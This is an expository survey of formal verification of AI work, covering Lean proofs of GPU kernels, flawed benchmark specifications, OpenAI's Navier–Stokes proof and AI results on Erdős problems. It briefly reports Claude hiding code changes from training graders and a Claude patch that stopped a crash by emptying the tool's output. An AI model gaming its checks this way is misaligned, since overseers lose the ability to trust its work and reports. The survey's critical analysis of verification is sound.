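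The verifier is sound if, for every question and every wrong answer, no model can make it accept with probability above s. This includes models with unlimited computing power that know exactly how the verifier works. The model's own ability, which the paper calls verifiability, is an average. It is the probability β that the model gives an answer and convinces the verifier when the question comes from a stated distribution. The model must convince the verifier with probability β and can do so with a wrong answer at most with probability s, so

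share of correct answers ≥ β − s

A verifier can check that 6 is the greatest common divisor of 84 and 30 without computing it. The model supplies 6 along with the integers −1 and 3, and the verifier checks that 84 × (−1) + 30 × 3 = 6 and that 6 divides both 84 and 30. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 also divides the left side of the equation, so it divides 6 and cannot be larger. If the model output 12, the verifier would reject it because 12 does not divide 30. It would also reject 3, because 84a + 30b is a multiple of 6 for all integers a and b and so cannot equal 3. The soundness error s, the probability that the verifier accepts a wrong answer, is therefore zero. Amit and colleagues trained a transformer to compute greatest common divisors and prove its answers correct.

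When such a model moves to a domain unlike its training data, β can fall to zero while s stays the same. The probability that an accepted answer is wrong depends on both. Suppose s is 1 per cent, and in the new domain the model answers only 0.1 per cent of problems correctly but can prove all of those answers. Up to 1 per cent of its wrong answers could also pass, so ten out of every eleven accepted answers could be wrong. Repeating the exchange five times with fresh random questions would reduce s to one in ten billion, making accepted answers almost certain to be right.

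Interactive proofs exist for every yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, including some for which no short written proof is known. The verifier must use less computation than the honest prover, since otherwise it could solve the problem itself.

One way to train these models is to reward them when the verifier accepts. *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs* (2025) notes that developers have widely adopted this kind of training. If the verifier is sound, a model has almost no way to earn the reward without being right. The graders in Anthropic's training exercises did not guarantee this, and Claude sometimes hid code changes from them.

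### Proofs about programs for graphics chips

Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *LARK*, apply proof checking to the low-level programs that run AI models on graphics chips (GPUs). Engineers call these programs kernels, but they have nothing to do with Lean's kernel. AI agents now write them faster than experts can review them. LARK tries to prove that such a program K computes the same result as a short reference program S, which a developer has written in the widely used software library PyTorch. The theorem has the form

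for every input x and every starting state σ that contains x: K finishes without a fault, and its output equals S(x)

A fixed translator, which no AI agent can alter, converts the program into Lean. LARK then has to prove that the program contains no data race, meaning that no part of it writes to a memory location that another part is using at the same time. Next, an agent groups the operations into larger segments, such as loops, and proves that the grouped version behaves identically. Finally, agents prove that the segments together compute what the reference program does. Lean checks every proof and returns its error messages to the agents.

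In one of the paper's examples, a matrix multiplication program of about 300 lines is missing one barrier, an instruction that makes threads wait for one another. Without it, one thread can overwrite data that another is still reading, which is called a race. The program may pass every test on a given chip because the threads happen to run in a harmless order. LARK cannot prove that the program is free of races, so it issues no certificate.

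In tests on programs for Nvidia chips, GLM 5.3 proved 10 of 12 single-operation programs, while two weaker models proved 3. Claude Opus 5.5 proved all five of the harder programs, which combine several operations, and GLM 5.3 proved one of them. In the remaining cases, the models ran out of attempts or budget before finishing a proof. A weaker model therefore certifies fewer programs, but its certificates are no less reliable.

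Zhang and colleagues also made 42 small changes that broke working programs, such as altering a loop limit or removing a barrier, and LARK rejected every altered version. They then tried ten programs from widely used open-source projects. LARK accepted nine and rejected the tenth for a data race, which was harmless because the program discards the affected value. LARK's condition rules out every race, so it sometimes rejects a program that works. The researchers had adapted all ten programs to fit the system, sometimes in ways that slightly changed their behaviour, and each theorem applies to the adapted version.

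A LARK certificate depends on more assumptions than a theorem about whole numbers because it is about hardware. The researchers compared their formal description of each GPU operation with real chips on random inputs, so this part of the proof rests on tests. An agent wrote the formal version of the PyTorch reference, and the researchers tested that too. LARK's theorem does not rule out writes past the memory that the surrounding software has reserved.

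LARK's proofs also treat numbers as exact, but chips round them. In exact arithmetic, (10²⁰ + 1) − 10²⁰ equals 1. In the usual 64-bit format, the computer rounds 10²⁰ + 1 to 10²⁰, so the result is 0. A program with a valid certificate could therefore still give a badly rounded answer, so the researchers check rounding with ordinary tests.

### Proving that the network itself is right

In all these systems, the generator can make mistakes, and the guarantee comes from the checker. Testing every input can prove that a particular network always answers correctly, if there are few enough inputs. The network that learned addition modulo 113 has 12,769 possible inputs, which a computer can test in moments. This method is infeasible for a language model, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ different ten-token prompts.

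A proof can be much shorter if it uses known facts about how the network works. The addition network scores answers by a formula with five cosines. With equal weights, the formula gives the correct answer a score of 5, and any other answer's score depends only on how far off it is. Checking all 112 possible errors shows that no wrong answer scores above 2.6 and that the highest-scoring wrong answers are off by 16. A proof that the real network's scores always stay within 1.2 of the formula's scores would therefore guarantee that the network is right on all 12,769 pairs.

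The hard part is to derive that limit from the network's parameters without trying every input. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross and colleagues proved lower bounds on the accuracy of small transformers that pick the largest of several numbers. Shorter proofs seemed to require a better understanding of the network. Small errors with no evident structure accumulated through the calculation, making it hard to keep proofs both short and informative.

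Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) note in *Neural Interactive Proofs* that traditional verification does not scale to the most powerful models. Even with unlimited computation, nobody could prove that such a model always answers correctly, because nobody has a formal specification of the right answer to every request. A developer can instead combine the model with a proof checker and guarantee the combined system, which releases a theorem only if the checker accepts its proof and otherwise gives no answer. The model may still hallucinate at the rates that theorists predict, but the checker stops its false theorems from reaching the user.

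### Statements that resist proof

A sound checker cannot make every true statement provable. In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent system that includes basic arithmetic, and whose axioms a program can list, has statements it can neither prove nor refute. For such a statement, p is zero for every model. Adamczewski notes that a conjecture in his benchmark could be of this kind, and then no model could solve it. Gödel also showed that such a system cannot prove its own consistency, so confidence in Lean's axioms has to come from outside Lean.

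There is also no general method for telling whether a search for a proof will ever succeed, as Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936. A program could list every possible string in order of length and check each one as a proof. It will eventually find a proof if the statement has one, but otherwise it will run for ever.

These results concern all statements at once, and little follows from them about a given collection. *The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) studied which laws imply which others, for laws such as x ◇ y = y ◇ x, where ◇ can be any operation that combines two elements of a set into one. No algorithm can answer this question in general, but volunteers and automated tools settled all 22,028,942 possible implications among 4,694 simple laws and checked the results in Lean.

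Small tables refuted many of the false implications. One such table defines x ◇ y on the set {0, 1} as 0 when x and y are both 1, and as 1 otherwise. This operation is commutative but not associative, since (0 ◇ 0) ◇ 1 = 0 and 0 ◇ (0 ◇ 1) = 1, so the commutative law does not imply the associative law. Other cases were far harder, and one took several months and more than 4,000 lines of Lean. When the project considered only finite sets, one implication and its mirror image remained unsettled.

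Cost often stops a search long before these theoretical limits matter. In OEIS Open, the success rate rose by roughly 10 percentage points for each tenfold increase in spending. If that trend continued, gaining another 20 points would require a hundred times the spending.

### Questions without formal rules

A proof checker cannot determine when someone was born or whether a translation from Kalamang preserves the meaning, because no axioms settle such questions. One alternative is to train a second model as the checker. Hammond and Adam-Day study this approach for tasks such as deciding whether code meets a plain-language description that is impractical to formalize. Their verifier learns from labelled examples, but a low error rate on those examples is a statistical result and may not carry over to a new domain or to a model that has learned to exploit the verifier's mistakes.

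A person can also act as the verifier. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, prove a limit on how often someone accepts a false claim after a series of small checks. One of their examples tests whether a matrix C is the product of matrices A and B. The verifier picks a random list r of zeros and ones and compares A(Br) with Cr, which takes much less work than multiplying A by B. If C is wrong, the comparison fails at least half the time, so C passes ten independent checks less than 0.1 per cent of the time.

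People also make mistakes while checking. If a reviewer overlooks one failed comparison in ten, a wrong product can pass one check 55 per cent of the time and all ten checks 0.25 per cent of the time. If the reviewer also misjudges one correct comparison in ten, a correct product passes all ten checks only 35 per cent of the time. Adding checks therefore catches more wrong products but also rejects more correct ones.

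The guarantee depends on a known limit on how often each check passes a false claim, whatever the model does to hide the error. For a matrix product, this limit can be proved mathematically. A language model can replace the reviewer only if someone can establish a similar limit for it; good average accuracy is not enough. The theorem also covers only claims that are definitely true or false, so it cannot certify that an essay is persuasive or that a policy is wise.

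## Audits of whether the proved statement is the intended one

Suppose a programmer wants a function that sorts a list of numbers, and specifies that no number in the output may be greater than the one after it. This program meets the specification:

`def sort(xs): return []`

If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be ordered, a useless program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, and a proof checker will accept the proof. The specification should also require that each number appear equally often in the input and the output. If it requires only that every number in one list also appear in the other, a program can turn [3, 1, 3] into [1, 3] and still satisfy it.

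Even a better proof checker would not detect a specification that differs from what the programmer wanted, because the formal text doesn't record the programmer's intention. The risk of proving the wrong statement is greater when an AI system searches for any program that passes. If a specification for sorting requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, and that program is shorter than a real sorting program and much easier to prove correct.

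### A benchmark with wrong specifications

Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism is not enough*, looked for such errors in CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 small programming problems in Lean. Each problem has an English description and a human-written reference specification. A model must write its own specification from the English and prove it equivalent to the reference. It must then write a program and prove that the program meets the reference.

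The researchers gave all 161 problems to three coding agents, based on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5. An agent could report success, failure, a defect in the problem, or a mismatch between two defensible readings of the English. It had to support any claim of a defect or mismatch with an argument or counterexample. The researchers merged and inspected the verdicts from Opus's runs, then sent every finding to CLEVER's authors, who accepted them all.

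The audit found arguably wrong reference specifications in 80 of the 161 problems. In 48 of these, the author had written the condition incorrectly in Lean. The most common such mistake, in 15 problems, was to write "and" instead of "if … then". For example, a square-root function should satisfy "if x ≥ 0, then result² = x". If the specification instead requires "x ≥ 0 and result² = x" for every x, no program can meet it, because x ≥ 0 is false for x = −1. In another 21 problems, the author had misread the English description.

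Four problems were impossible because of other fixed parts of the benchmark. One of them depended on the unproved Collatz conjecture, which says that repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing each odd n with 3n + 1 always leads to 1.

The three agents often certified programs against the flawed reference specifications (34, 33 and 24 of them), and a user who saw only Lean's verdict would have thought these programs were correct. Trying to prove programs correct revealed only about half of the defects, far fewer than comparing specifications did.

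The evidence for the 80 defects is good. Besides the authors' agreement, GPT-5.4 and Kimi attributed the fault to the reference in 76 and 62, respectively, of the 81 problems where Opus's merged verdict was a fault in the specification or in a definition it used. But these are short exercises from one benchmark, so the 50 per cent rate does not carry over to specifications that engineers have reviewed and used for years.

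Opus found faults in ten of its own 161 specifications in its first run, and in two after receiving written guidelines. These figures are less certain because they depend mainly on Opus's own judgement. In 151 of the 157 problems without impossible fixed parts, Opus produced both a specification it judged valid and a program with a proof. Writing the proof is therefore no longer the main obstacle on tasks of this size.

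### When the source leaves the intention out

In another 13 CLEVER problems, the reference was sound but the English could be read differently. Most such disagreements concerned inputs at the edge of the intended range. For example, "Return the largest number in the list" does not specify the result for an empty list. The researchers asked Opus to write several admissible specifications for each of 105 unresolved problems. Only 15 of its 290 attempts were equivalent to the reference.

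Source code can be just as incomplete. Trail of Bits' *Can chatbots craft correct code?* describes a test in which three models translated this C function into Python:

`int increment(int n) { return n + 1; }`

All three produced a Python function that returns `n + 1`. On most computers, the largest value of a C `int` is 2,147,483,647. C does not define what happens if a program adds 1 to that value, so the result may wrap round to a negative number or the program may crash. The Python function returns 2,147,483,648.

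The Python function gives the right answer for every input on which C defines one, and a proof could establish this. But the C programmer may have relied on how a particular compiler handles the remaining inputs, or may have known that those inputs never occur. The code is the same in both cases, so a translator cannot tell which applies without asking the programmer or finding other evidence.

Trail of Bits also describes a real case that resembles the empty-list program. A developer asked Claude to fix a crash in Vendetect, a tool that finds copied code. Claude's patch stopped the crash, but Vendetect's output was then empty.

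### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the Clay Mathematics Institute's Millennium Prize Problems asks whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can develop a singularity, where its speed grows without limit in a finite time. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced a proof that it can. In the proof, the fluid starts at rest and a smooth external force acts on it. A vortex spirals inwards, stretches and speeds up, while its total energy stays finite. Very large terms in the equations cancel so precisely that the force remains smooth as the speed grows.

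An unreleased model, which OpenAI describes as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, found the argument. About 10,000 agents worked at once in the successful group, which reached the proof about 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first agents. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to produce and verify a Lean version. OpenAI published the Lean version with a prose paper, which NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) describes as a dense 166-page manuscript.

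An audit must therefore check separately whether the Lean theorem is valid, whether it states the announced result, and whether the prose proof is correct.

Lean's acceptance is strong evidence that the theorem is valid, provided the trusted parts discussed in the previous section are correct. Quanta Magazine reported on the day of the announcement that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result. OpenAI's code repository, *NavierStokesAndEuler*, points to instructions for checking the proof with Comparator, the independent checker that Adamczewski used.

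To confirm that the theorem states the announced result, someone has to read how the Lean code defines smoothness, energy and a solution. According to the repository, the theorem is that for every positive viscosity (the fluid's internal friction) there are smooth starting conditions and a smooth force for which no smooth solution with bounded energy lasts for all time. This is option C in the Clay Institute's official description, and a second theorem covers option D, the version for a flow that is periodic in space.

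Eight months before OpenAI's announcement, Skrivan said on the Lean community's forum that he thought an earlier public Lean statement of the problem was wrong, and asked whether experts had checked it (Vergo and Skrivan, 2026). One of his concerns was that the code made a solution's time T a real number. Real numbers are finite, but the problem asks about solutions that last forever, so a careless statement about T could replace a famous open problem with a much easier one.

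A formal statement can also match the official wording but miss what mathematicians wanted to know. Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that OpenAI's result clearly meets the Clay Institute's wording, which dates from 2000 and allows an external force. But most experts wanted to know whether a fluid can develop a singularity without a specially designed force. In September, three mathematicians posted a proof that OpenAI's method cannot answer this question. The official wording had been public and known to experts for 26 years, but few had considered that the answer might depend on the force.

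### Comparing the prose proof with the Lean proof

In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared parts of OpenAI's paper with the corresponding Lean code and found that the two contain different arguments. They make no claim about whether the prose proof is right.

One mismatch concerns an equation Nφ = F, in which N differentiates φ in a fixed direction on a torus (a square with opposite edges joined). The prose paper bounds φ and its derivatives up to order m by the derivatives of F up to order m + 4. The closest Lean theorems require derivatives of F up to order m + 5.

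Both arguments write F as a sum of waves, one for each pair k of whole numbers. If F has r bounded derivatives, the size of wave k shrinks at least as fast as |k|^(−r). Solving for φ can multiply this by |k|, and taking m derivatives multiplies it by |k|^m. The terms then shrink like |k|^(−3) if r = m + 4, and like |k|^(−4) if r = m + 5. In two dimensions, their sum is finite whenever the exponent is below −2, so either version works. The Lean bound is weaker because it uses one more derivative, but F has derivatives of every order, so that one is always available. The mismatch is not a reason to think that the prose bound is false.

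The other mismatch is larger. To show that two solutions of the constructed problem have the same velocity, the prose paper bounds an integral involving their difference in pressure. Its bound depends on the size of the velocity difference, while the Lean bound also depends on how fast that difference varies in space. The Lean bound holds at every moment, and the prose bound holds at almost every moment. Bastounis and colleagues consider the two bounds hard to compare. The prose proof cites a published theorem about the Riesz transform, an operation that relates pressure to velocity. The Lean proof instead uses an easier property of the same operation and compensates with an inequality involving an extra derivative.

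The researchers used GPT-6 Astra to help find the differences and told it in the prompts that they suspected a mistranslation. This could encourage false alarms, but their paper also works through the published formulas and code, which anyone can compare. Because the researchers were looking for mismatches, their two examples do not show how much of the 166-page paper differs from the Lean version.

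An experiment in the same paper shows how such differences can arise. The researchers gave GPT-6 Astra a true theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1, with a wrong proof that factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 this product is −1, while the original expression is 1. When asked to write the argument in Lean, the model used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean accepted this proof, which confirmed the theorem, but the submitted argument was still wrong.

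Deutschlandfunk Nova, a German radio station, reported in October that the team had found the mismatch after two weeks of detailed checking, that OpenAI had confirmed it, and that independent researchers were still reviewing the solution. In a later Hindustan Times article, *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen says he thinks the Lean code does contain a solution to the problem. OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

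The theorem is therefore better supported than the paper that explains it. NPR reported in September that mathematicians believed the paper's proof was technically correct but very hard to learn from. If they based that belief on the Lean check, it doesn't extend to the paper's individual steps. The Lean theorem is enough for someone who only wants to know whether a singularity can form, but a mathematician who wants to reuse the bound with m + 4 derivatives has to check the prose argument for it.

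### Whether faithful translation is impossible in general

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithful translation of mathematical prose is harder than the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program will ever stop. They imagine a textbook with a long list of polynomials. For one polynomial p, the author defines n as the smallest natural number for which

p(n, x₁, …, x_k) = 0

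has no solution in natural numbers. The author then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is trivial, but r exists only if some n has no solution.

If p = x₁ + x₂ − n, every n has the solution x₁ = n, x₂ = 0, so r does not exist. Lean still accepts a translation that uses a standard function for the smallest member of a set, because this function returns 0 for an empty set. The translation therefore sets n = 0 and r = 1, and the resulting proof is of a true statement about a number the author never defined.

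A translator that always recognised such cases would have to decide whether some n has no solution. A program can confirm that a solution exists by searching for it, but failing to find one so far does not show that none exists. The halting problem involves one unlimited search, while the textbook question requires an unlimited search for n and, for each n, another unlimited search for a solution. Polynomials with nine or more unknowns can encode the behaviour of any program, and the paper uses this to prove that the question is undecidable even for a machine that could solve the halting problem. Definitions with more layers of "for every" and "there exists" make the question harder without limit.

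The theorem applies to a translator that must always answer, either with a faithful translation or with a correct statement that none exists, and not to one that may say "I can't tell". The argument also assumes that a translator must refuse a text that refers to a nonexistent number. The translator could instead state the author's hidden assumption, that such a number exists, as a separate claim and leave the proof to someone else. It would not need to know whether the claim is true, just as it can translate "there are finitely many primes" without endorsing it.

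A worst-case result also gives little information about how often ordinary texts cause this problem. Mathematicians usually prove that a number exists before they calculate with it, and the Equational Theories Project settled 22 million cases of a question that no algorithm can answer in general. The mismatches in the Navier–Stokes proof don't involve undecidability, since m + 4 and m + 5 are plainly different. The example is more useful as a warning that a default value in Lean can hide a missing assumption.

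### Ways to check a formal statement

Lean checks the proof, so people have to read only the theorem and the definitions it depends on. These are a few lines long for a sorting program. Reading them for the Navier–Stokes theorem requires an expert, but is still far less work than reading the whole proof. Readers can still miss errors, since people wrote the 80 wrong specifications in CLEVER.

Auditing every statement by hand also becomes impractical when an AI system produces thousands of them. In spring 2026, Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 45,000 verified Lean declarations. Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users who examined some of the translations. One of them, Jack McCarthy, looked at a book for which Meta claimed to have formalised 56 per cent of the target statements, and could not find a formalised statement without a fatal error. Meta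 had checked the translations for faithfulness mainly with other AI models. Comments on individual books don't establish an error rate for all 26, but they show that AI reviewers can miss very serious errors.

Two people or models can also formalise the same text independently and prove their versions equivalent, as CLEVER requires. This catches mistakes that only one of them made, but it can miss a shared mistake, and it can reject a sound version based on a different reading of an ambiguous text. The equivalence proof can also be vacuous. CLEVER asks for a proof that any program meeting one specification on all inputs also meets the other, and vice versa, which is trivially true if no program can meet either specification. Opus proved two such vacuous equivalences. Sosso and colleagues recommend comparing specifications input by input, or requiring a program that provably meets each one.

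Testing a specification on examples takes less work. For the input [3, 1, 3], a correct sorting specification accepts [1, 3, 3] and rejects both [] and [1, 3]. If a task has only one right output, a developer can also prove that the specification accepts exactly one output for each input. This rules out the empty-list program, provided the specification accepts the real sorted list. Tests miss many errors. Sosso and colleagues found 80 wrong references in their audit, whereas an earlier study they cite flagged 18 problems as defective by testing CLEVER's specifications on generated inputs.

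None of these methods checks a prose proof. A model could translate the Lean proof back into English, but Bastounis and colleagues point out that someone would then have to check the translation and compare its reasoning with that of the original prose proof. The translation might still give mathematicians a more readable account of the argument Lean verified.

### Proofs about the physical world

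A formal text can define a list of numbers completely, but it can only describe a car or a fluid approximately. The Navier–Stokes equations treat a fluid as continuous and ignore its molecules. No real fluid can move infinitely fast, so OpenAI describes the singularity as a breakdown of the equations as a model of the fluid. Because the theorem is about the equations, experiments have to establish where they describe water.

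A safety proof applies only under the conditions it assumes. A car travelling at speed v with constant deceleration a stops within a distance of v²/(2a). At 20 metres per second and a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared, this is 25 metres, so a proof that the car always stops within 30 metres is valid in that model. On ice, where the deceleration is 2, the car needs 100 metres. An engineer can allow for ice by assuming only that the deceleration is at least 2, but the car must then keep a 100-metre gap even on a dry road. The new proof still doesn't cover a surface where the deceleration is 1 and the car needs 200 metres.

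*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes building AI systems around proofs of this kind. In this approach, a world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that, according to the model, the system meets the specification. The guarantee can be a limit on the probability of harm, and the model can include uncertainty about the world.

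Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the model leaves out something important, and the verifier proves that the probability of serious harm is at most one in a million if the model is right. The overall limit is then slightly above 1 per cent. Proving a limit of one in a billion instead would barely change this, so most of the effort to lower it would have to go into improving the model.

Andrew Dickson made the related criticism in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that the AI threats of greatest concern are too complex to model precisely, and that nobody could measure the starting conditions in enough detail. A proof that a new molecule is harmless, for instance, would need a reliable model of the human body.

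Dalrymple and colleagues accept that the guarantee holds only relative to the model, so the disagreement is mainly about which domains can have models good enough to be useful. The proposal is most plausible for machines that engineers design to behave predictably. Even then, tests have to check that the formal description matches the hardware, as with LARK's proofs about graphics chips. The proposal is much less plausible for biology or human behaviour, where people did not design the system and often don't know which details matter.

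Engineers can also monitor whether the world behaves as the model predicts, and switch to a safer mode when it does not. For example, a car can slow down if its brakes are weaker than the model assumed. This works only if the discrepancy appears before the harm. When a patient takes a new molecule, the first sign that the model was wrong may be an unexpected, harmful reaction.

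## The record of AI proofs on open mathematical problems

A model that solves a textbook problem may have been trained on the solution. An open problem has no known solution to copy, so it tests whether a model can go beyond the answers in its training data. That data may still contain closely related theorems and methods, so open problems are not a domain without training data.

Establishing that a problem is open takes some care. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the twentieth-century mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the claim was wrong. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs a website listing Erdős's problems, explained that "open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found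 solutions in published papers that he had missed.

Solutions to truly open problems vary in how original they are. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom describe a spectrum from reproducing a known proof to recombining known results in ways that count as real research. Even a famous problem may need only a small change to an existing method, and experts can take a long time to tell a significant new idea from a repackaged old one. A theorem can therefore be new even if every technique in its proof is old. Lean can verify such a proof but can't assess its originality.

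### First Proof

In February 2026, eleven mathematicians gave AI systems ten problems from their own research in a challenge called First Proof. Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* reports that participants had a week to solve them. The mathematicians had already solved the problems, so they were not strictly open. But the proofs had never been published, so no model could have learned them from its training text.

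OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes an unreleased model's attempts at all ten problems. The company posted them on 14 February and at first said six were likely correct, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 'Impossible' Math Problems*. By 20 February, after comments from experts, it still thought five (problems 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10) had a high chance of being correct, but accepted that the sixth, its answer to problem 2, was probably wrong. A Lean check could have caught the error. Several other attempts were still under review.

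OpenAI's staff sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked promising in earlier attempts, and asked it to expand parts of proofs after experts had commented. For some problems they chose the best of a few attempts. The model was still in training and improved during the challenge, solving problems 9 and 10 first and the others later. Five out of ten is therefore not the success rate of a single, unaided model.

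Adamczewski and Bloom describe a second round in which the organisers removed much of this uncertainty. The organisers ran four AI systems themselves and had thirty expert referees grade 39 submissions without knowing who had produced them. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade. This figure combines the best results of all four systems, so each system may have solved fewer than seven. Referees could ask for revisions to a flawed proof instead of rejecting it, so their grades are less definite than the results of a Lean check.

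### The unit-distance conjecture

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly 1 apart. A row of 100 points with spacing 1 has 99 such pairs, and a 10 × 10 grid with the same spacing has 180. A finer grid can have more pairs per point. In a large grid with spacing 1/5, most points have 12 others at distance 1. Four are five steps away along a row or column, and eight are three steps away in one direction and four in the other. A grid of n points therefore has nearly 6n pairs. A spacing of 1/65 gives most points 36 such neighbours, or nearly 18n pairs.

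With a well-chosen spacing, the number of pairs per point grows without limit as n increases, but more slowly than any fixed positive power of n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does fundamentally better, meaning that for every ε > 0 the number of pairs stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough.

In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved this conjecture. A disproof needs a fixed δ > 0 and arrangements of n points, for arbitrarily large n, that each have at least n^(1+δ) unit distances. A single arrangement is not enough, because the conjecture allows exceptions for small n. Anyone checking the result therefore has to follow a proof that covers infinitely many arrangements.

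Nine mathematicians, including Bloom and the Fields Medallist Timothy Gowers, verified the argument. The GitHub user plby later published a formal Lean proof of the counterexample in *Erdos90*. The two checks complement each other, since the experts could judge whether the argument answered Erdős's question and Lean could check every step.

Other researchers have also built on the result. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* lists five later papers, including one in which Bloom and three colleagues disprove the sum-product conjecture for real numbers. Mathematicians have to work through a construction to adapt it, so they have a good chance of noticing an error. Bloom and Adamczewski call the solutions to this and two other famous Erdős problems a "watershed moment". Bloom's support is somewhat more credible because he had publicly rejected OpenAI's claims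 in October.

Some disproofs are much easier to check. In July, Levent Alpöge presented an explicit counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, which he said he had found using Claude Fable 5. The conjecture concerns functions that use polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another. It says that such a function has a polynomial inverse if its Jacobian determinant, which is computed from its partial derivatives, is a non-zero constant. For example, (x, y) → (x + y², y) has determinant 1 and the inverse (x, y) → (x − y², y).

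The conjecture is false if a function with a constant non-zero determinant sends two different points to the same place, because such a function has no inverse. Anyone can check a counterexample like this by computing the determinant and substituting the two points, without following the search that found it. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that most open problems do not have answers of this kind, because they ask for a proof of a general statement.

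### Ten results with Lean proofs

On 1 August 2026, OpenAI announced ten results from an internal version of GPT-6 Astra. They included better limits on how densely spheres can fill high-dimensional space, the first proof that some groups are not "sofic" (roughly, that finite groups cannot approximate them), and solutions to three Erdős problems. People prepared the manuscripts with the model's help. The model then formalised each argument in Lean, which makes these results much better supported than the First Proof attempts, provided the formal statements correctly express the claimed results.

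Another of the ten concerns games in which two players who cannot communicate answer a referee's questions. Suppose the players' best strategy wins one round with probability 0.9. If they treated 50 rounds separately, they would win them all with probability 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 per cent. But when the referee asks all 50 pairs of questions at once, the players can coordinate their answers across rounds and may do better. According to OpenAI's theorem, their chance of winning every round still falls exponentially with the number of rounds, even if they share entangled quantum particles.

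This problem was open, but mathematicians had worked on closely related problems for years. *Parallel Repetition for Entangled Games via Conditional Relative Entropy* (2026) cites OpenAI's result alongside earlier theorems for special kinds of entangled games. A model could probably have learned methods from those theorems, but not the general proof.

Willison (2026) understood OpenAI to have spent less than $2,000 on each problem, but the announcement gives roughly $2,000 as the total price of the tokens needed to find the ten solutions, or about $200 each. That figure excludes the work of writing the manuscripts and formalising the proofs, as well as any unsuccessful attempts at other problems. Willison noted that OpenAI had not said how many such attempts there were.

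OpenAI first claimed that nobody had made progress on the main result for any of these problems in at least a decade. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports that OpenAI later changed this wording. Stephen Miller, a mathematician at Yeshiva University, said that the sphere-packing proof depended on an argument from a 2016 paper he had co-written, and that OpenAI had presented this argument as its own. The key step in the proof about sofic groups combined ideas from two papers, published in 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, nevertheless called the result "creative and at the same time elementary".

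The theorems are valid despite the missing citations, but the omissions change what the results show about the model. Both proofs seem to be towards the recombination end of Adamczewski and Bloom's spectrum. The earlier papers had been public for years, so they were probably in the training data, although the model could have rediscovered the ideas.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that most came from one fixed procedure, which used the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking time per result.

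International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* describes some of the largest claims, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question in theoretical computer science, and a proof that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The Riemann Hypothesis would lower that limit to 1/2. The zeta result was an exception to the fixed procedure, and people edited its text for readability. At the time of release, the mathematical community had not confirmed either claim.

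The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), a sign error invalidated the central argument of one manuscript and a construction that two others used. OpenAI revised another 14, repairing proofs, correcting statements and clarifying assumptions. According to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, OpenAI said an internal audit found the problems, but another Infobae article credits outside experts with finding the error behind the withdrawals.

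About 42 per cent of the main results had Lean proofs. The withdrawn results probably did not, because a Lean proof of the right statement would have established the theorem despite a sign error in the prose, and OpenAI could have corrected the manuscript instead of withdrawing it. This inference does not extend to the 14 revised manuscripts. Some of those may have had Lean proofs, since a Lean proof can differ from the prose it accompanies, as in the Navier–Stokes case.

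The three withdrawals are 0.4 per cent of the manuscripts, and the withdrawals and revisions together are 2.4 per cent. These percentages are not error rates, because nobody could have checked all 722 manuscripts in a day. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious. He is mainly concerned about the results without Lean proofs. The withdrawals show that errors can spread between papers that depend on one another, since a single wrong sign affected three of them.

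Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist and Lean expert at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field. Infobae reports that he found seven of them relevant and only one formally verified. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, thought that OpenAI should have announced the verified results first, so that readers could concentrate on whether the theorems were new and interesting without also having to check for mistakes.

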